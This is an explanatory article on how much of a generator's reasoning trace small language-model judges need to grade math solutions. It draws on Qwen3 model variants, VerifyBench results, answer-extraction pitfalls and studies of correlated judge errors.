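# How much of the reasoning a language-model judge needs to tell right math answers from wrong ones

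## What a judge of math answers does and what it can be shown

A language-model judge is a language model that assesses the output of another model. In mathematics, the judge receives a problem and a proposed solution and labels the solution correct or incorrect, or it receives several solutions and picks the best one. Developers use such judges to grade benchmark answers, to supply the reward signal when training new models, and to choose an answer when a model has produced many solutions to one problem.

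The generator is the model that wrote the solutions, and a candidate is one of its solutions to a given problem. Generators usually write out their reasoning before giving an answer. This reasoning trace, or chain of thought, can run from a few lines to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Anyone setting up a judge must decide how much of the trace to show it. The decision is hardest when the judge is a small model (up to about 8 billion parameters), which is cheap to run but less able to work out difficult answers itself.

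### One problem and three candidates

Take the question of how many positive divisors 72 has. The answer is 12, and three candidates might go about it as follows.

Candidate A factors 72 as 2³ × 3². A divisor can have zero to three factors of 2 and zero to two factors of 3, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 divisors. Candidate B starts from the same factorization but leaves out the cases where a prime is absent from a divisor, so it counts 3 × 2 = 6. Candidate C repeats B's mistake, then claims that each divisor counted so far has an uncounted partner and doubles 6 to get 12. C's two errors cancel for 72, but for 12, which is 2² × 3, the same method gives 4 divisors when there are 6.

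The shortest view a judge can have of a candidate is its final answer, which appears in a LaTeX \boxed{} command so that a program or a judge can find it. A solution summary is a brief write-up, written by the generator after its thinking or by another model later. A terminal window is the last part of the trace, measured in tokens, in steps or as a share of the trace's length. The longest view is the full trace.

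| View | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed answer | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Summary | Four choices for the 2s, three for the 3s: 12 | Three choices for the 2s, two for the 3s: 6 | Counting exponents and pairing divisors gives 12 |
| Terminal window | 4 × 3 = 12 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| Full trace | Every step, all sound | The missing zero exponents | The missing zero exponents and the unjustified doubling |

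A judge that sees only the boxed answers can't tell A from C, and it can reject B only if it knows the answer or works it out. The terminal windows are more likely to mislead it, because all three lines are correct arithmetic. B's error is in how it got the 3 and the 2, which comes before the window. A summary may reveal an error or hide it, depending on what its writer kept. B's summary reveals the mistake, while C's sounds like a method. Only the full trace is certain to contain both of C's errors, but the judge still has to find them, and in a real trace they may be hard to spot among abandoned attempts and re-checks.

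Whether C counts as correct depends on how correctness is defined. *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses the common rule that a response scores 1 if its answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, so C scores 1. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a stricter standard, used to choose examples for an early stage of training Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team also removed responses that showed guesswork or whose summary disagreed with the thinking before it. Under answer matching, a judge that rejects C for its faulty reasoning is marked wrong, so candidates like C need separate experiments.

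### With or without the answer, singly or side by side

Some judges receive the reference answer, the known correct result. They mostly have to find the candidate's answer and decide whether it equals the reference. The Qwen Team used such a judge in training, giving Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a reference answer for each query and asking it to score the response. A fixed program can do the same job when the format is strict, but the team wanted a model because a program will reject a right answer in an unexpected form. A judge with the reference can still fail by extracting the wrong answer from the candidate. In the divisor example, though, a judge that has the reference answer, 12, needs only the boxed answer to accept A and reject B.

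Without the reference answer, the judge can either solve the problem itself and compare answers, or check the candidate's steps. Comparing answers requires only the candidate's boxed answer and a judge strong enough to solve the problem. The judge can't check steps it doesn't see, so showing it more of the candidate's reasoning could help with the second method.

A judge may also see candidates one at a time, in pairs or as a list. It gives a single candidate a verdict or a score, but from a pair or list it picks the best one. If exactly one candidate is correct, random guessing succeeds half the time with a pair and one time in *n* with a list of *n*. A list also lets the judge compare answers across candidates. Shown the answers 12, 6 and 12, it can choose 12 because it appears twice, without checking any step. Good results on lists of boxed answers may therefore come more from counting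 matching answers than from checking the math. If every candidate in a pair or list is wrong, the judge has to pick a wrong one unless the prompt lets it decline.

### How instruction-tuned and thinking models lay out a solution

An instruction-tuned model directly writes a worked solution that ends in the boxed answer. A thinking model first writes a long trace between two markers, then a separate answer for the user. Qwen3 is convenient for comparing the two because its developers have released it in both forms.

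Every Qwen3 model in the first release, in April 2025, had a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode. In thinking mode, the model writes its trace between the markers and then gives its response. Non-thinking mode keeps the markers but leaves nothing between them. The user switches modes with a flag in the prompt or a setting in the chat template, the program that formats a conversation for the model. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the smaller models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned both modes by distillation, which means they were trained to imitate the flagship models.

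In July 2025 Alibaba split the modes into separate Instruct and Thinking models, which Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called a reversal of the April design. The 4-billion-parameter versions are Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which never writes a thinking block, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which always does. For math, Qwen recommends asking either model to reason step by step and box its final answer. *Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507*, a copy of the official documentation from the hosting company FriendliAI, recommends allowing the Instruct model 16,384 output tokens. Qwen recommends 32,768 for the Thinking model, and 81,920 for competition problems.

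The same four views therefore cover different text for the two kinds of output. An instruction-tuned model's response is both its full trace and its write-up. A thinking model's write-up is a separate, short text after the closing marker. Xu and colleagues measured write-ups of 500 to 580 tokens from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose whole output averaged 16,500 tokens before they began training it. A judge that reads only the part after the marker thus reads about 3% of what the model wrote.

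The same researchers recorded lengths and scores for several 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students.

| Generator | AIME 2024: mean tokens | AIME 2024: correct | AIME 2025: mean tokens | AIME 2025: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, thinking on | 18,000 | 73.6% | 22,300 | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 7,200 | 26.9% | 5,500 | 20.2% |
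| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 7,900 | 60.4% | 7,400 | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | not reported | 84.7% | not reported | 79.2% |

Instruction-tuned models can still write long solutions to hard problems, in this case nearly 8,000 tokens. The accuracy gap between the July siblings is 33 points on AIME 2025, and it seems to be widest in the small models. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 80.5% against 61.3% for the 30-billion-parameter pair, and 92.3% against 70.3% for the 235-billion-parameter pair.

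Mean lengths depend heavily on the problems and on the token limit the experimenter sets. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B averages 744 tokens with thinking on and 153 with thinking off. A judge needs very little compute to read a full trace of that length. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B in thinking mode averaged 17,400 tokens when Xu and colleagues capped its output at 32,000, compared with 22,300 in the table, where the cap was 48,000. Model size seems to matter less. *Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models* (2025) gives means between 15,100 and 16,900 thinking tokens on AIME 2024 for the Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with four to six of the 30 traces reaching the cap of 32,768.

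A trace that hits its token limit may have neither a boxed answer nor a write-up, which leaves two of the four views missing. This happens often enough to affect experiments. With a 16,000-token limit, 55.7% of Qwen3-4B's outputs on AIME 2025 were cut off unfinished. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the thinking variants of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B sometimes never close the trace, and its evaluations forced thinking to end at 32,000 tokens. Qwen3 can answer after such a forced stop, but the write-up then rests on incomplete reasoning. Qwen's sample code for the Thinking model separates the trace from the answer by looking for the closing marker, and if it finds none, it treats the entire unfinished trace as the answer. An experimenter who uses this code to build a summary-only view would therefore give the judge the whole trace for exactly the candidates that failed to finish.

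The later small models have gone back to the April arrangement. Qwen3.5-4B has both modes and thinks by default, according to Qwen. The 2-billion-parameter version also has both but answers directly by default, according to FriendliAI's *Qwen3.5 Highlights*. The newest open release, Qwen4-35B-A3B of December 2026, is too big to count as small, but it also has a setting that turns reasoning off, along with adjustable levels of reasoning effort, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

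### Measuring a judge

Accuracy is the share of a judge's verdicts that match the labels. The true acceptance rate (TAR) is the share of correct candidates that the judge accepts, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. If a fraction *p* of the candidates is correct, then

accuracy = *p* × TAR + (1 − *p*) × (1 − FAR).

Accuracy is a flawed measure of a judge because it depends on *p*, which the generator determines. A judge that accepts everything has a TAR and a FAR of 100%, so its accuracy is *p*. The table below compares that judge with a hypothetical one that accepts 75% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, using the AIME 2025 scores of the two July models as the values of *p*.

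| Judge | Accuracy on Thinking-2507 candidates (79.2% correct) | Accuracy on Instruct-2507 candidates (46.1% correct) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 79.2% | 46.1% | 0.50 |
| TAR 75%, FAR 10% | 78.1% | 83.1% | 0.825 |

The judge that doesn't read the solutions has the highest accuracy on the thinking model's candidates. A reader who compared its accuracy across the two columns might also wrongly conclude that it judges solutions from thinking models far better than those from instruction-tuned models.

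The last column measures discrimination, or how well a judge separates correct candidates from wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random correct candidate scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. If a judge scores three correct candidates 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones 0.6 and 0.3, the correct candidate scores higher in five of the six correct–wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance would give 0.5. For a judge that only answers yes or no, AUROC equals (1 + TAR − FAR) / 2.

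A judge's discrimination, or how well it tells correct candidates from wrong ones, is separate from how readily it accepts them. A judge that scores every correct candidate 0.95 and every wrong one 0.85 has a perfect AUROC of 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 it accepts them all. Raising the threshold to 0.9 fixes this, though no threshold would fix a judge with an AUROC of 0.5.

AUROC can also mislead when experimenters pool candidates from different problems. For example, an easy problem might have nine correct candidates out of ten, and a hard problem only one out of ten. A judge that gives 0.9 to every candidate on the easy problem and 0.1 to every candidate on the hard one gets a pooled AUROC of 0.90. Its AUROC within each problem is 0.5, so it would be useless for picking a solution. Its scores reflect only the difficulty of the problem, which it can recognize without reading the candidates.

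### Why not always show everything

Reading full reasoning traces costs a judge's operator much more than reading short write-ups. Eight thinking-mode candidates from Qwen3-4B on an AIME 2024 problem total about 144,000 tokens at the average length above. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's closed flagship, costs $1.50 per million input tokens. At that price, reading the eight traces costs about 22 cents, while reading eight write-ups of 550 tokens each would cost less than a cent. Over a thousand problems, the totals are $216 and $6.60, not counting the judge's output.

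The traces may also exceed a small judge's context length, which is the most text a model can handle at once, including its own output. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists context lengths for the original Qwen3 models of 32,000 tokens at 1.7 billion parameters and 128,000 at 4 and 8 billion. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models could not take in the eight traces as a list, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model could not compare even two of average length. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 has a context length of 262,144 tokens, which would hold all eight traces and leave about 118,000 tokens for the judge's own reasoning, but it could not hold sixteen. Judging candidates one at a time gets around the limit, but the judge can no longer compare them directly and still has to read just as much.

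Experimenters cannot always choose how much of the reasoning a judge sees. Some providers of closed models return only the final answer, or the answer with a summary of the reasoning, so an outside judge has neither the full trace nor its end. With open models, the trace can be lost by accident. Qwen advises developers to leave thinking out of earlier turns, and the chat template for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 removes it automatically. If an experimenter gives this model a candidate as an earlier turn, instead of pasting it into the question as plain text, the judge may see only the write-up in a test that was meant to use the full trace. At least one newer model keeps earlier traces by default, according to *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, Unsloth's guide to running that model locally.

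## VerifyBench: judging with the correct answer in hand

A judge that has the reference answer only has to find the candidate's final answer and compare the two. It may still err by picking the wrong expression out of a long trace or by treating 2√2 and √8 as different numbers.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyBench*, measured how often small and mid-sized judges make such mistakes, and whether showing them the full trace instead of the boxed answer helps. (SLMJury, another test of small judges, also supplies a reference.)

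### The benchmark and its four settings

The team collected 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, at the level of university courses or national and international competitions. QwQ-32B, an open thinking model from Alibaba, answered all of them, with a limit of 32,768 tokens and an instruction to box its final answer. Its responses averaged 4,553 tokens and often contained self-corrections and intermediate results.

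Two annotators compared each response with the reference answer, and a third person reviewed their labels. For 200 questions per subject, two annotators then repeated the check. Agreement scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.92. The annotators accepted equivalent notation and could use the trace to interpret an answer, but they marked a response wrong if it derived the right result and then gave a different final answer. The guidelines also mention correct logic, so it isn't clear how the annotators treated right answers that rested on faulty steps.

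Some of the judges are trained verifiers, fine-tuned for this task. These are the xVerify family (0.5 to 9 billion parameters), general-verifier and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. The others are general models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, namely Qwen2.5-Instruct, Qwen3 and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Every judge received the question, the reference answer and the same prompt. Across the four settings, the judge saw either the candidate's boxed answer or its full trace, and its own output was limited to either 8 tokens or about 4,000. Eight tokens leave room only for a verdict, so judges that reason before they decide, including all the Qwen3 models, produced no valid verdicts under that limit.

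### Results with the full trace

Each cell below gives accuracy and then recall, another name for the true acceptance rate.

| Judge reading the full trace | All subjects, 8 tokens | All subjects, 4,000 tokens | Math, 8 tokens | Math, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B | 88.8 / 88.7 | 88.6 / 84.8 | 79.6 / 64.9 | 79.4 / 54.1 |
| xVerify-3B | 89.2 / 85.4 | 89.4 / 85.4 | 81.3 / 56.9 | 81.2 / 56.9 |
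| xVerify-8B | 90.0 / 85.5 | 90.1 / 85.5 | 81.6 / 55.8 | 81.6 / 55.8 |
| xVerify-9B | 91.0 / 84.8 | 90.9 / 88.7 | 83.0 / 54.1 | 82.8 / 64.9 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | no verdicts | 81.9 / 86.4 | no verdicts | 76.2 / 81.2 |
| general-verifier | no verdicts | 79.0 / 93.0 | no verdicts | 68.8 / 88.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 83.5 / 93.7 | 82.4 / 75.9 | 78.2 / 92.0 | 77.9 / 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 84.1 / 91.6 | 84.8 / 80.2 | 78.4 / 90.6 | 78.1 / 59.1 |
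| Qwen3-8B | no verdicts | 84.4 / 90.8 | no verdicts | 70.8 / 74.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | no verdicts | 91.1 / 93.7 | no verdicts | 85.4 / 80.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | no verdicts | 77.1 / 88.7 | no verdicts | 64.7 / 74.6 |

Mathematics is much harder for these judges than the overall scores suggest. xVerify-8B accepts 93% of the correct physics candidates but only 56% of the correct math ones, even though it has the right answer in front of it. The published percentages fit a total of 999 math candidates, of which 362 were correct, and 997 physics candidates, of which 876 were correct. Physics therefore supplies over half of all the correct candidates and dominates the overall recall. (The percentages for biology fit only 249 candidates, far fewer than the 1,000 or so that the paper describes.)

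These counts also give the false acceptance rate, which Li and colleagues don't report. In mathematics, xVerify-8B's accuracy of 81.6% amounts to 815 right verdicts. It accepted 202 correct candidates, so the other 613 right verdicts were rejections of wrong ones. It therefore accepted 24 of the 637 wrong candidates, or 3.8%. The same calculation gives about 12% for Qwen3-14B, 27% for R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, 31% for Qwen3-8B and 42% for general-verifier. These rates may be too high for judges that reason at length, since running out of tokens before giving a verdict would also have lowered their accuracy.

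xVerify is thus a very strict judge, and strictness pays on this set, where rejecting everything would already be right 64% of the time. By accuracy, xVerify-8B beats R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B by more than five points. Their discrimination is almost the same, with an AUROC of 0.76 for xVerify-8B and 0.77 for the smaller model. Qwen3-8B reaches 0.72 and Qwen3-14B 0.84.

Some of the recall figures can't be right. In every subject, xVerify-0.5B's recall under each output limit is identical to xVerify-9B's under the other, so one of the two published tables probably swaps the two models' figures. The recall figures for the Qwen2.5 models are suspicious too. These models give their verdicts directly, so a higher token limit should hardly affect them, and their math accuracy changes by less than half a point. Yet the 7-billion-parameter model's math recall falls from 92% to 48%, so its accuracy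 is safer to use than its recall.

### Who gains from the full trace

The paper gives most of its results for the boxed answer alone as charts. The comparisons below combine the paper's text and tables with values from a chart in the preprint (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025, *VerifyBench*).

| Judge | Output limit | Measure | Boxed answer | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-3B | 8 tokens | math recall | 49.5% | 56.9% |
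| xVerify-8B | 8 tokens | math recall | 47.8% | 55.8% |
| xVerify-9B | 8 tokens | math recall | 53.9% | 54.1% or 64.9% |
| xVerify-9B | 8 tokens | overall accuracy | 89.1% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 8 tokens | math accuracy | 50.6% | 78.4% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 4,000 tokens | overall recall | 94.0% | 86.4% |

The xVerify models gain a little from the full trace. The 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions each accept nearly 30 more of the 362 correct math candidates, but xVerify-9B's accuracy in chemistry falls from 96.5% to 96.3%. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B loses almost eight points of recall with the full trace.

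Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct appears to gain the most, but much of its 28-point gain may have little to do with evidence in the trace. On boxed answers, it correctly judged only about half of the wrong math candidates and about half of the correct ones. Li and colleagues say that general models often fall back on literal string matching, but a judge that did so would reject nearly every wrong answer. The scores are consistent with guessing, or with a model that often fails to produce a readable verdict in eight tokens.

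When a reference is available, the boxed answer therefore gives a judge trained to compare answers most of the information it needs. The experiment used only one generator, a thinking model, so it can't show whether the reasoning would matter more or less in the shorter solutions of instruction-tuned models.

### What the trace adds and what it spoils

The boxed view depends on a program that copies the contents of the last \boxed{} in the response. If the response has no box, the judge gets nothing, while a judge with the full trace can still find the answer in a closing sentence. The trace can also explain the candidate's notation, for example whether the *k* in a boxed 3*k* + 1 may be any integer or only a positive one.

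To resolve other ambiguities, the judge needs the question, which it has in all four settings. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives an example in which the question asks for a torque in newton meters, the reference is 6.79 Nm and the candidate's answer is 6.79. The missing unit is harmless because the question specifies it. Similarly, 1 + 3.14 may be an acceptable answer to an applied problem whose reference is 1 + π, but not to one that asks for an exact value.

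But a long trace also contains many expressions that aren't the answer. Suppose a response to the divisor problem works out that 72 has 12 divisors, then questions that result and boxes 6. A judge that sees only the boxed answer compares 6 with the reference answer, 12, and rejects it. A judge that sees the full trace may find the 12, match it to the reference and wrongly accept the response. Zhao and colleagues, who build a library of comparison rules from a judge's past errors, test new rules on cases like this, where a correct intermediate value precedes a different final answer. Of the library's seven groups of rules, the one for invalid or conflicting outputs contributed most to accuracy.

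Programs that extract answers run the same risk. The extractor in *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) first looks for an explicit statement of the final answer, then for less explicit ones and boxed expressions, then for the word "answer". If all fail, it takes any number or expression it can match, which may not be the answer. A manual check found no such errors in that study.

### When the format hides a correct answer

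A generator may solve the problem and still fail the check because it wrote its answer in an unexpected place or form. DAPO-Math, a collection of training problems, comes with a prompt that requires the last line to be "Answer:" followed by the result, and a program that searches the last 300 characters of the response for that line.

Suppose candidate A from the divisor example ends with "So 72 has \boxed{12} positive divisors." The program searches for "Answer:", doesn't find it, and scores the solution 0. If it also looked inside boxes, it would extract 12 and score the solution 1. If the candidate had instead written \boxed{4 \times 3}, the improved program would extract the right expression but still reject it when comparing strings, because "4 \times 3" and "12" are different text. A symbolic algebra program would find that they're equal.

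The effect on measured accuracy can be large. In the blog post *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 with thinking off on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They compared a request for a boxed answer with the DAPO prompt and program, drawing 16 responses per problem.

| Generator | Boxed format | "Answer:" format | Gap in points | Correct boxed answers missed, as a share of all responses |
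|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 81.0% | 39.1% | 41.9 | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 60.4% | 20.1 | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 52.9% | 30.4 | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 52.8% | 29.6 | 2.7% |

The last column covers MATH-500 and two years of AIME together. The smallest model most often ignored the instruction and boxed its answer. These boxed answers don't account for the whole gap, and Sang and colleagues attribute the rest to worse reasoning under the unfamiliar instruction. But the DAPO program also requires an exact string match, while the boxed condition used a more forgiving test of equivalence, so part of the gap they attribute to reasoning could come from correct answers written in another notation.

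A follow-up from the same team, *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), avoids this problem by scoring identical responses in three ways. The responses came from Qwen3 with thinking on, under the "Answer:" prompt. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the original program gave an accuracy of 18.6%. Also checking inside boxes raised it to 78.2%. Math-verify, a program that compares expressions with symbolic algebra, gave 96.4%. The answers it newly counted as correct included 0.5 for 1/2 and *x*² − 2*x* + 1 for (*x* − 1)². The second would be wrong if the question had asked for a factored expression, so an algebraically equal answer isn't always correct.

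The team then trained Qwen3-8B to write shorter responses, which also simplified its notation. Its accuracy rose from 18.6% to 85.0% under the original program but fell from 96.4% to 93.0% under Math-verify, partly because Math-verify couldn't extract some plain-text answers that had no box.

Academic work finds smaller but still substantial effects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites evidence that the choice of extraction method can shift scores on the larger MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based programs accept are correct, but the programs recognize only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. In one audit, four setups of common math checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten but equivalent answers.

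Rule-based checkers can miss most correct answers when the answer formats are harder. *StudyBench* (2026) ran one on 6,720 answers from Qwen3-8B, then passed everything it rejected to a DeepSeek model. The checker accepted 739 answers and the model accepted another 1,753, so if the model's verdicts are right, the checker found only 30% of the correct answers.

### Newer judges

Language-model judges recover many of these answers but accept more wrong ones. In one comparison on MATH-500 that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Some judges approve a response consisting only of a colon, even when they have a reference answer.

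Recent scores come mostly from another benchmark of the same name, *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). It covers general, logical and mathematical reasoning. Its standard set has 2,000 responses, half of them correct, and a harder set has 1,000 responses on which five large judges split three to two. Zhao and colleagues added results in August 2026.

| Judge | Standard set | Hard set |
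|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Math-verify | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 82.5% | 78.1% |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 90.0% | 84.6% |
| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | 96.6% | 91.9% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini with AutoVerifier's rules | 96.8% | 92.4% |

On ordinary cases, a 4-billion-parameter model that was not trained as a judge still judges well when it has the reference answer. On the hard set, Qwen3-8B is no more accurate than a judge that rejects everything. The way the hard cases were selected puts it at a disadvantage, since three of the five large judges used to pick them were also Qwen models. Training and tools help a lot at this size. CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B, which can run calculations and convert units, scores within a point of the much newer GPT-5.4-Mini system on both sets.

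The labels may soon limit further progress. Zhao and colleagues examined 80 cases from four benchmarks in which their system still disagreed with the official label. They attributed 53 to the annotation or an ambiguity and the other 27 to errors by the judge.

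## Judging without a reference answer, with and without the reasoning

A judge that sees only a question and a boxed answer, with no reference answer, has to solve the problem itself. How well it judges depends on how often it reaches the right answer and how often it makes the same mistake as the candidate.

### A judge that solves and compares

Suppose the judge sees two boxed answers, one correct and one wrong. It solves the problem, picks the candidate that agrees with its own answer, and guesses if neither does. Let *c* be the probability that it reaches the correct answer and *m* the probability that it reaches the wrong candidate's answer. In the remaining 1 − *c* − *m* of cases it guesses, and half of those guesses are right, so

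probability of picking the correct candidate = *c* + (1 − *c* − *m*) / 2 = (1 + *c* − *m*) / 2.

With *c* = 0.6 and *m* = 0.1, the judge's own answer matches the correct candidate's in 60 of 100 cases and the wrong candidate's in 10. It guesses in the other 30 and gets 15 right, so its accuracy is 75%. If *c* = *m*, accuracy is 50%, so a judge that solves 40% of the problems but reaches the wrong candidate's answer equally often does no better than chance. If *m* is larger than *c*, it does worse than chance.

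The same formula applies when the judge sees candidates one at a time. If the judge accepts only answers that match its own, it accepts correct answers at rate *c* and wrong ones at rate *m*, so its AUROC is (1 + *c* − *m*) / 2. In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) derive this result for what they call a latent solver, a judge whose verdict depends on whether the candidate agrees with the answer it would have given, and they call *c* the judge's competence.

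Their simplest case assumes that a judge that gets the answer wrong is equally likely to choose any of the wrong answers. With *k* possible answers, *m* is then (1 − *c*) / (*k* − 1), and the AUROC is above 0.5 only if *c* is above 1/*k*, the success rate of random guessing. For a four-option question and *c* = 0.6, *m* is 0.13 and the AUROC is 0.73. For an open-ended question with the same *c*, *k* is so large that *m* is close to 0, and the AUROC rises to about (1 + *c*) / 2, or 0.80.

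Most math problems are open-ended, which should help judges of this kind, but mistakes in mathematics are rarely spread evenly over the possible answers. In the divisor problem, a judge that leaves out the zero exponents will get 6, as candidate B did, and prefer B to A.

The choice of problems used to measure *c* also matters. Only a problem that the generator sometimes gets wrong can have both a correct and a wrong candidate, and such problems tend to be harder for the judge too. A benchmark score includes many easier problems, so it overstates the competence to use in the formula. Chen and colleagues evaluated Claude Sonnet on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found two more reasons to be cautious about benchmark scores. The model scored 84.0% on the questions it finished, but 62.6% when they counted unfinished attempts as failures. On comparable questions that it was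 less likely to have seen in training, it scored 54.7%.

### When the judge makes the candidate's mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. In the published answers of 71 models to four-option questions, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a set of 349 models, mostly on ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

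With a 60% agreement rate and *c* = 0.6, the formula gives *m* = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the AUROC falls from 0.73 to 0.68. Even 0.68 is probably too high, because it assumes the judge is as likely to be right when the candidate is wrong as when the candidate is right. The rates come from older models on multiple-choice questions, so they don't give a value of *m* for competition math.

Stronger judges have this problem too. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy, and found that judges favor models similar to themselves. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, they overestimated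 the accuracy of most weaker models, especially those from the same company. They underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because the key marked correct answers wrong when they differed from its own.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 21 post-trained models judge their own answers, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families. The judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and the nine benchmarks included GSM8K and AIME. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues also measured how much the share of correct answers increased when they kept only the answers a judge accepted. The increase was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged those from other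 families.

This is a reason for someone judging Qwen3 solutions with a small model to pick one from another family, though doing so won't make the errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that judges of two kinds, from several vendors, made many of the same errors when grading against written criteria.

### Does competence predict discrimination?

Chen and colleagues compared how often a judge solved a set of questions with how well it judged another model's answers to them. Each cell in the table gives the judge's competence, then its AUROC. Attempts that ran out of tokens count as failures.

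| Judge | GPQA (4 options) | Factual questions (open-ended) | Research math (5 options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 63% / 0.74 | 57% / 0.74 | 27% / 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 73% / 0.76 | 80% / 0.80 | 8% / 0.31 |
| MiMo-7B | 42% / 0.47 | 42% / 0.67 | 11% / 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 37% / 0.48 | 35% / 0.75 | 14% / 0.45 |
| Qwen-7B | 26% / 0.55 | 33% / 0.77 | 21% / 0.32 |

On research mathematics, no judge solved much more than the 20% of questions expected from guessing, and none could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. The DeepSeek-V4-flash row is the most useful because the same judge could both solve questions and tell right answers from wrong ones on two tasks, but could do neither on the third. On GPQA, DeepSeek-8B and MiMo-7B solved well over the 25% expected from guessing but still judged answers at chance, as would be expected if they made many of the same errors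 as the generator.

Two small judges do better on factual questions than the formula allows. With a competence of 35%, DeepSeek-8B should reach an AUROC of at most 0.68, but it scores 0.75. The most likely reason is that its AUROC pools candidates from different questions, so a judge can raise its score by recognizing hard questions. For Claude Sonnet on this task, pooling raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.86. The judges also saw the candidates' reasoning, so they may have had more information than the formula assumes.

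A judge that could solve a question may not do so before judging. According to *Do Before You Judge* (2025), the link between answering a question correctly and judging someone else's answer to it is stronger when the judge uses its own answer as a reference.

### Judging a worked solution

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, gave judges the candidate's whole worked solution. They used 15 instruction-tuned models, from Gemma2-2B to GPT-4o, as both generators and judges. The math part of the study has 2,347 problems from eight benchmarks. Each generator wrote 64 solutions per problem, and the judges assessed eight of them, half correct and half wrong where possible. Each judge wrote an assessment before giving its verdict. Zhou and colleagues rated a problem as harder when a smaller share of all the models' attempts solved it.

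Judges accepted more of the correct solutions as the problems got easier, while their rejection of wrong solutions showed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that judges work out their own answer and compare it with the candidate's. On a hard problem the judge's answer is often wrong, so it rejects a correct solution.

To test this explanation, they had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's assessments and look for mistakes in any solving GPT-4o had done itself. It found such mistakes in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems. GPT-4o probably did some solving in more of them, since this count leaves out cases where it solved without a mistake. The count includes partial and implied solutions, so GPT-4o didn't necessarily solve the whole problem each time. The other false rejections may have come from objections to the candidate's steps.

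A judge that solves the question and compares answers can score below chance. Zhou and colleagues saw this on hard logic questions, some of which had three options. If the judge always gets a three-option question wrong, it never accepts a correct candidate, but it accepts a wrong one about half the time because their answers match. With *c* = 0 and *m* = 0.5, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.25.

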